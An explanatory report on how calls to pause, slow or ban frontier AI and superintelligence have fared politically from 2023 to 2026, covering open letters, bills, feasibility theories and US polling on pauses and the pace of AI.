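# How Close Calls to Halt Frontier AI Have Come to Political Feasibility, 2023 to 2026

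## What the calls ask for and how they began

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) by training ever larger models with ever more computing power. Since March 2023 scientists, campaigners and politicians, and more recently some of the companies' chief executives, have argued that this work should stop or slow down because nobody yet knows how to control much stronger systems. Journalists tend to call any such demand "an AI pause" in headlines, but the demands differ enough that a politician who would vote for one might well strongly oppose another.

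Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Companies and regulators use the term to distinguish the largest and possibly riskiest models from less capable technology, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it, so a rule that uses one named model as its limit soon becomes outdated.

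Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. Several leading companies say they aim to build it. Since September 2026, the White House has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the idea of a pause in June 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Each generation could speed up work on the next, leaving people less time to check each new system. The Internet Governance Project was unimpressed by this, and in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) it described the worry of 2023 returning with more rational-sounding arguments.

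### The kinds of halt

In this report, "halt" means any stop to frontier AI development. Demands for a halt, or for something close to one, differ in four ways.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | What ends it | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Usually the training of models above some level | A set length, or until a date still to be decided | The calendar | The few developers able to train such models |
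| Conditional moratorium | Development of a class of systems | Open | Stated conditions, such as proof of safety or a working regulator | Every developer under the law or agreement |
| Ban | Development of a class of systems, usually superintelligence | No built-in end | Only repeal | Everyone under the law; supporters usually want it worldwide |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright; the pace drops | Open | Often a judgment that safety work has caught up | The leading developers, together |
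| Pause mechanism | Nothing yet | It stands ready | Does not apply | Governments build it; developers accept inspection |
| Data center moratorium | Construction of the facilities that run AI | Often a fixed term | A date, or new rules on power, water or land | Builders in one town, county, state or country |

One text can combine more than one of these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and also stop other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and model reviews in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the second provision as a temporary pause. But it has no end date, so it is a conditional moratorium that could last as long as Congress and the agency took to act.

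Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month. He wanted a pace at which "risk prevention has time to keep up", as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Supporting a pause mechanism like this commits people to less than calling for a slowdown, because they can sign the request without wanting any stop today.

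The table includes data center moratoria mostly because people confuse them with the other calls. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for one. But a town can vote for a moratorium because of electricity bills, without any view on superintelligence, and the developer can often build in the next county instead.

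In US debate in 2025, "the AI moratorium" often meant a freeze on state laws that regulate AI, rather than a pause in AI development. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year version in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Its backers wanted fewer limits on AI companies, so anyone searching that year's news or polls for support for "an AI moratorium" will find many people who opposed a halt.

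### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, began the public argument with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm caused by AI.

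A few days later, the Institute's staff narrowed the demand in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). They explained that AI research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. They suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation used in a training run and stopping runs above a threshold, but they gave no number. They conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but told readers worried about other countries catching up that six months was too short for that to happen. These answers are in tension, because a pause short enough to keep other countries from catching up would end before the rules it was meant to allow time for were ready.

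They cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments worked out rules for doing them safely. The Future of Life Institute listed other technologies on which society had "hit pause" in a footnote to the letter itself. Its examples included human germline modification, which changes DNA that descendants inherit, and gain-of-function research, some of which makes pathogens more dangerous.

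Among the signatories, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew much of the attention. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed, and both had advised on the text. The Decoder found Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind on the list. By 31 March, after people had maliciously added some false names, the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures.

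*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signatories it covered had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The two MIT students, writing for a course, sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Some wanted to give cautious developers cover, while others hoped to prompt regulators to act or to get the public's attention. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause improbable, partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep it.

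The sample is tiny and self-selected, and can't be generalised to the thousands who signed later, but it fits what the organisers said. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many experts wanted a moratorium. The failure to get one is also weaker evidence against a halt than it seems, because hardly anyone involved had been counting on success.

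Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the Institute had cited. The letter's first reference is to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and hides who is responsible for them. They argued that it also draws attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They agreed with parts of the letter, including the proposal for watermarks on synthetic media, but rejected the framing of AI as a path "where our only choice is how fast to run". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' outputs.

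In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined this dispute between researchers of present harms and researchers of future ones. They found considerable common ground, including support for many of the same policies, but thought one root difference was how likely each side considers AI to escape human control. The common ground may be enough for regulation in general but probably not for a halt, because someone who thinks the risk of losing control is negligible has little reason to stop a training run, even if they want the company running it to be strictly regulated.

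Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, 2023). Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

No pause followed. By September 2023, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, was talking to Axios about "slowing down" AI instead. A year after the letter, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote of the companies that "if anything they have sped up". He contrasted this with government activity: President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of that the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021,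 two years before the letter. The more modest judgment in Axios, that the letter helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI, seems safer.

By the definitions in the table, the letter called for a pause. The pause would cover training runs above a rough level at a handful of companies and end after six months, although the words "at least" left room for an extension. The Institute set no condition for restarting, so the labs could have resumed after six months without agreeing on anything. One sentence in the letter, read alone, does describe a conditional moratorium, because it says developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive".

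### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its next big attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is a single sentence of thirty words, far shorter than the Institute's previous attempt, and it targets a more distant technology. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only with strong public buy-in and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

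The signers were remarkably varied. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which is the launch announcement under a later date, lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, five Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treats the signature of Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of President Trump, as telling. It contrasts this with the White House, where the science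 adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Institute.

The statement's page shows 71,390 ordinary signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the Institute's list of its open letters shows 134,015.

Signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell said in the launch announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above it is a conditional moratorium, because two stated conditions would end it. How much it differs from a ban depends on whether anyone could ever meet those conditions. The statement sets no test for a broad consensus or a strong buy-in and names no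 body to judge them, so opponents of superintelligence could keep saying for decades that the conditions are unmet.

It is harder to tell what would stop under the superintelligence statement than under the 2023 demand, which used computing power as a measure that a company could apply to its next training run. Superintelligence did not exist in October 2025, and the Institute described it inconsistently, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks" in the announcement and at "essentially all cognitive tasks" on the statement's page. On a strict reading, a company with superintelligence as its stated goal would have to give up much of its frontier work, but on a loose reading it could start training its next model immediately and call it something else. Hardin even presented the initiative as an alternative to slowing AI down, with controllable tools for medicine, energy and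 education in place of superintelligence.

The sentence also doesn't settle who must comply. A prohibition implies government action, and a worldwide one would require rival governments to agree. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for both Bannon and Rice to sign it, but it also means that neither has endorsed any particular law.

### Main events to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
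- May 2023: The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founds the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht.
- 30 May 2023: AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
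- 22 September 2025: Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announces a call for international AI "red lines" at the United Nations.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic raises the idea of a pause in a text on recursive self-improvement.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government for tools to slow AI if needed.
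- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a global slowdown; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agree.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced development.
- 24 September 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomes world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of the US Congress, with control from January 2027.
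- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes five principles for AI legislation, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: AI safety experts warn that Amodei's proposed law would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

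## What political feasibility means and how to measure it

The political feasibility of a policy is the chance that a government would adopt and keep it if its supporters made a serious attempt, given the people and institutions that can block them. A policy can be popular, wise or easy to enforce without being feasible in this sense.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite a poll majority as evidence that a moratorium on superintelligence has broad support "at the level of desirability". They observe that most critics instead attack its feasibility, arguing that each state may have a reason to carry on even if all states might be better off if they all stopped. Popularity is also different from desirability, since most people can want a bad policy or dislike a good one.

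Enforcement raises other problems. To stop large training runs, a government would have to find the chips, gather them into data centers that inspectors could monitor, and check that nobody was using them for a forbidden run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates such technical problems from political ones like public dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to admit inspectors. He classes lobbying and refused inspections as reversible. But he thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, and it could eventually let people train dangerous models on a few unmonitored chips. If he is right, a halt might become politically possible only after governments had lost the ability to enforce it.

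A veto player is a person or institution whose consent a policy needs. The veto players for a US law are the House, the Senate and the president, and in practice most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Britain has fewer veto players because one party normally controls both the government and Parliament. A worldwide halt would need the consent of at least the US and Chinese governments. AI companies have no formal veto, though they can lobby the people who do. Voters have no veto between elections either, which is partly why a policy that a large majority supports can go unadopted for years.

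### The Overton window

Politicians and journalists usually discuss political feasibility in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can back without being thought extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He died in 2003 without writing it down, and his colleague Joseph Lehman named it and taught it to other think tanks. As Lehman (2009) explains it, Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line from most government intervention to least. At any time, a group of neighboring policies on the line is acceptable, and a politician who backs anything outside that group risks losing office.

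The Overton window can shift, widen or narrow. Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* attributes most movement to slow changes in social values, which politicians follow more than they lead. On this account, a halt would have moved into the window if politicians who face competitive elections endorsed it and did not suffer at the polls. One endorsement is weak evidence. Lehman thinks a politician who steps outside the window is either a rare leader able to move it or someone inviting a very tough re-election campaign, and nobody can tell which until the election.

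The main weakness of the Overton window is that people usually locate it afterwards. The Mackinac Center infers that Prohibition was once inside the window because the US government banned alcohol, and that it is outside now because virtually no politician wants to ban it again. This is a reasonable way to describe history, but it is circular as a forecast, because someone who wants to know whether Congress could pass a halt would have to wait for Congress to pass one.

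The New Republic's *The Flaws of the Overton Window Theory* adds that Republican and Democratic voters now have separate windows, with no national one. The kinds of halt also do not fit neatly on a single scale. A county's ten-year moratorium on data centers, for example, is a heavier intervention than a pause mechanism in some ways and much lighter in others.

A popular version of the Overton window theory holds that an extreme demand makes a milder one look reasonable. Glenn Beck, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, spread something like it in his best-selling thriller *The Overton Window* (2010), in which one character describes putting "a false extreme at both ends". In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias calls this a mutation of Overton's idea, which was to persuade people that a proposal is good. He thinks calls to abolish the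 police made police reform look politically dangerous rather than moderate. He agrees that Bernie Sanders's advocacy of single-payer health care made Joe Biden's later plan look moderate, but thinks this worked because single-payer is a reasonable idea. So supporters of a slowdown can't assume that a bill to ban superintelligence will help them, because that depends on whether people find the ban sensible.

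### Kingdon's problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon published a fuller account in 1984, based on the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes its three "streams", which run mostly independently of one another.

One is attention to problems, since officials could worry about a huge number of things but seriously attend to few. Sudden changes draw attention, so a jump in unemployment from 6 to 10 percent gets more notice than a rate that is always 10 percent. Disasters also draw attention, mostly when they confirm a worry already in the back of people's minds.

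Specialists develop policies, often for years and before anyone in power has asked for them. Kingdon called part of this process "softening up". The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces a passage in which he describes people floating ideas, introducing bills, making speeches, and then amending their proposals and floating them again. Proposals tend to survive if they look workable, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, and have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials.

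Politics, the remaining stream, covers elections, pressure from interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood. By this he meant public opinion as politicians perceive it, which may differ from poll results.

Major change needs all three streams to come together during a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. (This window is a period of time, unlike Overton's, which is a range of policies.) Movement can therefore happen in any stream, through an AI accident that gets sustained attention, a workable method for checking on other countries' chips, or an election that replaces a committee's leaders. A bill that dies can count as movement if its authors learn what to change and try again. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, drawing on Kingdon, lists several reasons a window closes, including that "no single alternative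 emerges". This could be a problem for people who agree that AI is moving too fast but disagree on whether they want a pause, a slowdown or a permanent ban.

Cairney and Zahariadis concede that researchers have not fully worked out how to tell when a window has opened. They cite political scientist Paul Sabatier's complaint that windows seem to appear as a deus ex machina when scholars explain events afterwards. Elections are a partial exception, because everyone knows their dates in advance. The theory may also apply less well outside the US. There, a proposal that officials can't easily implement would normally need years of softening up. But in a Chinese case study they discuss, technical difficulty helped by drawing the high-level attention needed to change established rules.

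Kingdon mainly explained how issues reach the agenda. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) addresses the separate question of why governments never adopt some policies that reach the agenda.

### The chance of success given a serious attempt

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from a rough definition: a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They distinguish a categorical test of feasibility from a comparative one. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this into two formulas. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some person or organized group has an available action A for which

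P(O | A) > 0,

meaning that the outcome has some chance of happening if they take that action. Only hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limits of a budget, reduce the chance to zero. Nearly every halt passes this test, since no law of physics prevents governments from closing data centers.

Lawford-Smith thinks the more useful notion comes in degrees:

SF(O) = P(O | max A).

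The scalar feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best action available. Soft constraints, such as the economic system, institutions, culture and other people's motives, lower this probability without making it zero. It also matters whether the outcome would be stable, which is why the definition at the start of this section asks whether a government would keep a policy as well as adopt it.

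Feasibility depends on who is acting. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that would require Kim to let them go. How easy an action is also doesn't determine how likely it is to succeed. Putting all your money on black at a casino is very easy, but it will double your money slightly less than half the time. Similarly, signing an open letter takes a minute, but that tells us little about the chance that its demands will be met.

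On this account, feasibility rises whenever an obstacle weakens, even if nobody introduces a bill or makes a speech. But no one can observe the probability directly, so any figure for it is an estimate.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that the formula assumes people will try. Lawford-Smith assumes this so that people can't escape an obligation merely by refusing to meet it. Wiens replies that everyday judgments of feasibility take some kinds of unwillingness into account. Well-meaning people may not try if the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate, and Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. Roussel and colleagues find the same difficulty in their game-theoretic model of two rival states. In one range of cases, called "Trust", both states prefer a joint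 moratorium to a race, but each fears pausing while the other carries on.

This objection is strong if the person acting is the US president, because a president's reluctance to stop without China is a large part of what we want to measure. It matters less for the definition used here, which treats the halt's supporters as the people acting. We can then assume their effort and count the reluctance of everyone else, including presidents and company heads, as an obstacle.

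### A six-step scale

None of these accounts includes a way to measure political feasibility. The scale below was created for this report and is not an established index. It records public events that later researchers can check.

| Step | What counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voiced by recognized figures | Well-known scientists, officeholders or company heads ask for it | Whether many others agree |
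| 2. Favored by a majority in polls | More than half of a representative sample supports it | Whether they care enough to change their votes |
| 3. Written as a bill | A legislator introduces a text that would impose it | Whether it will ever get a vote |
| 4. Backed by a major party or moved by a committee | A party adopts it, or a committee votes to send the bill on | Whether the remaining veto players consent |
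| 5. Enacted | It becomes binding law, or governments ratify a treaty | Whether anyone enforces it |
| 6. In force and obeyed | Developers comply, and outsiders can check | Whether it lasts |

Some steps are much harder than others. A single legislator can take a proposal to step 3, but step 5 usually needs the consent of every veto player, so reaching step 3 does not mean a proposal is close to step 5.

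Proposals can also skip steps. Yglesias writes in Slow Boring that marriage equality was close to unthinkable in the US in 1991 and became national law through growing popularity and litigation, so its supporters did not need Congress to pass a bill first. AI companies could likewise skip steps 3 to 5 by agreeing among themselves to stop, though the agreement would reach step 6 only if outsiders could verify it. Steps can be reversed too. Prohibition was written into the US Constitution, but according to Lehman the social movement behind it was too weak to sustain it. It is therefore better to record each step separately than to give only the highest one reached.

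Polls can show that opinion has moved only when pollsters ask the same population the same question at different times. If 60 percent of respondents support a six-month pause one year, and in a later year 70 percent oppose building superintelligence before it is safe, support for a halt may not have grown. Wording has become a particular problem since September 2026, because respondents who follow the White House's usage may take "super intelligence" to mean any AI.

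A measure of political feasibility should count failures as well as successes. The total number of bills introduced can only go up, so it will look like progress even if every bill dies in committee. The record should also include lost votes, refusals by companies and abandoned promises. Each entry should have a date, because a proposal that returns with more sponsors is doing better than one that nobody has touched for two years.

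Each kind of halt needs its own score, and so does each country. A town's vote against a data center does not raise the score for a ban on superintelligence. When a text combines several demands, each should be scored separately, as with the permanent ban and the conditional moratorium in the Sanders and Casar bill.

A low score describes present conditions and does not prove that trying is pointless. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible*, warns that some criticisms are self-fulfilling. The warning is partly right, because other people's expectations are among the soft constraints, but it does not justify inflating the score.

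### The six-month pause in April 2023

By April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the six-month pause had clearly reached step 1 because well-known people had signed the letter. It had probably reached step 2 as well. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Institute, report that about 60 percent of people polled in 2023 supported the pause, but this is a single figure from a time when most respondents had only just heard of the idea.

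The proposal for a pause seems to have gone no further. No bill to impose a pause appears to have been before the US Congress, neither major US party had adopted the proposal, and no leading developer had agreed to pause voluntarily. Europe's proposed AI Act would regulate AI without pausing its development, so it does not raise this score.

Kingdon's account helps explain the gap between steps 2 and 3. GPT-4 and the letter had quickly drawn attention to the problem, but the policy was unfinished. The proposed limit on computation had no number, so a legislator had little to copy into a bill. The politics had hardly changed either, with the next congressional election more than eighteen months away.

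The score also depends on whose action we consider. A pause was highly feasible for the leading developers acting together, because they only needed to delay their next large training runs for six months. The Institute had only a small chance of bringing one about, because the best it could do was try to persuade those companies.

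## Public support for a pause since 2023

Roussel and colleagues' figure of about 60 percent support in 2023 is a fair summary of widely varying polls. Support for a pause in AI development ranged from 51 to 69 percent in polls taken within three weeks of one another in April 2023. Opinion can hardly have moved that much in three weeks, so most of the spread must come from differences in the questions and samples. Comparisons between 2023 and 2026 have the same problem because pollsters have rarely asked the same question twice.

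### Polls on a pause or a ban

YouGov (2023) was the first to ask about a pause, on 3 April, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter. It told 20,810 US adults that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 41 percent strongly supported a pause, 28 percent mildly supported it, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure.

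The question gave only the supporters' argument, so YouGov tested whether this had affected the result. From 7 to 11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions. The original wording got 61 percent support. A version that also cited critics, who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, got 60 percent, and a version with no arguments got 57 percent. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error was at least five points and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

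The same wording got 69 percent support in one poll and 61 percent in the next, about a week later. Question order may partly explain the difference. People in the first poll had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, while those in the second had just considered nine ways humanity might end, of which AI ranked only fifth for concern. The letter was also fading from the news, and chance probably played some part. An eight-point gap between two polls is not enough to show that the public changed its mind.

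Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found the lowest support that month. It surveyed 2,444 adults through the online platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the US population. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. Support was 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed and 20 percent neutral. The neutral option can't fully explain the lower support, because it should have reduced opposition too, and opposition was higher than in either YouGov poll. The more balanced wording or the different pool of respondents probably also contributed.

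*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) repeated YouGov's question between May and July 2023 as part of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI. It found 69.1 percent support, or 65.9 percent when the question included the critics' view. The support YouGov first found therefore outlasted the week when the letter was in the headlines.

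Pollsters later changed the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey about a pause on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" that would last "until stronger regulations are in place". Two months later, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents read about possible benefits and risks of advanced AI before rating several approaches to it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an "immediate pause until safety is proven". The 64 percent figure that the Future of Life Institute (2025) highlighted comes from a different question, about whether superhuman AI should wait until developers can prove it safe.

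In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported the proposal's pause and ban together.

| Pollster | Dates | US sample | What the question proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, with supporters' fears | 69% for, 13% against |
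| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | About a third of 1,000 citizens | The same, word for word | 61% for, 19% against |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | About a third of 1,000 citizens | The same, plus critics' view | 60% for, 20% against |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | About a third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% for, 22% against |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Pause, both views, neutral option | 51% for, 25% against |
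| AIMS, by Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 1,099 people | YouGov's original question | 69.1% for |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause until stronger regulation | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until proof of safety | Just under two-thirds for |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

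Since the polls offered different answers, it helps to count only the people who took a side:

support / (support + opposition).

Among respondents who either supported or opposed a pause, support in April 2023 was 84 percent in YouGov's first poll (69 / (69 + 13)), 72 to 76 percent across the three versions in its second poll, and 67 percent in Rethink Priorities' figures. It was 80 percent in Verasight's 2025 poll and 73 percent in Data for Progress's 2026 poll, both within the April 2023 range. The polls show no sign of a trend, but differences between them could hide a real change of up to ten points in either direction.

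Later polls proposed stricter halts, so steady support could mean that support for a pause has grown. Verasight and Bryson Gillette described conditional moratoria instead of a six-month pause, and Data for Progress added a permanent ban. This reasoning holds if respondents weigh the length of a halt, but it is doubtful that many do. "Until stronger regulations are in place" may even sound more reasonable than an arbitrary six months, because it gives the halt a purpose.

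Support for a ban depends heavily on what else people can choose. Anthis and colleagues found 62.9 percent in favor of banning AI smarter than humans in 2023. When Bryson Gillette offered a range of options in 2025, only 30 percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, and roughly another third would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The evidence for placing a conditional moratorium at step 2 of the scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for placing an indefinite ban there. The Data for Progress result can't separate support for the two, since people who liked only the temporary part may have accepted the ban along with it. The White House's broader use of "super intelligence" may also have affected some answers.

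Most supporters of a halt do not seem to think that superintelligence means certain extinction. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 22 percent agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 percent disagreed. Support for a pause is about three times as high as agreement with that statement. Some supporters presumably think extinction is possible but not certain, and others may have more ordinary worries, such as losing their jobs.

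### Polls on the pace of AI

People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The earliest figure on pace also comes from AIMS. Anthis and colleagues found that 48.9 percent of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were uncertain. In February 2026, 63 percent of respondents chose "too quickly", according to Pew Research Center's chart *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The chart comes from *Americans and AI 2026*, a larger study in which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that even younger adults leaned negative on AI's speed.

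Other pollsters asked similar questions during 2026. In a January Fox News poll, covered in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59 percent of voters chose "too quickly". YouGov (2026) reported the highest figure, 71 percent, in May. Its later polls found lower figures, including a July survey of 1,559 citizens (YouGov, 2026). Most recently, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 percent in a poll by AP-NORC, a joint center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting people sign up, which usually makes a sample more representative.

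| Pollster | Dates | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, by Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
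| YouGov | 25–27 July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, by Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Reported worry was six points lower in the second of YouGov's two May polls, taken three weeks after the first. This is more likely because the first poll gave people no way to say they were unsure than because worry fell. The first poll's three answers add up to 100 percent, while about one in eight respondents expressed no view in the second.

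AIMS and Pew are a better match because both recorded many unsure respondents, 19 percent in one and 16 percent in the other. From AIMS to Pew, the "too fast" share rose by 14 points and the "about right" share fell by 11. The rise is probably real, since every 2026 poll is at least ten points above the 2023 figure. Its size is much less certain, because the 2026 polls differ from one another by as much as 12 points and the 2023 figure comes from a single survey of about 1,100 people.

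Most of the increase seems to have happened before 2026. Pew's 63 percent in February is almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September, and YouGov got 65 percent in June and 63 percent in July, apparently with the same question. AP-NORC's interviews began twelve days after Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown. Either their calls had little immediate effect on this question, or they persuaded some people while putting others off.

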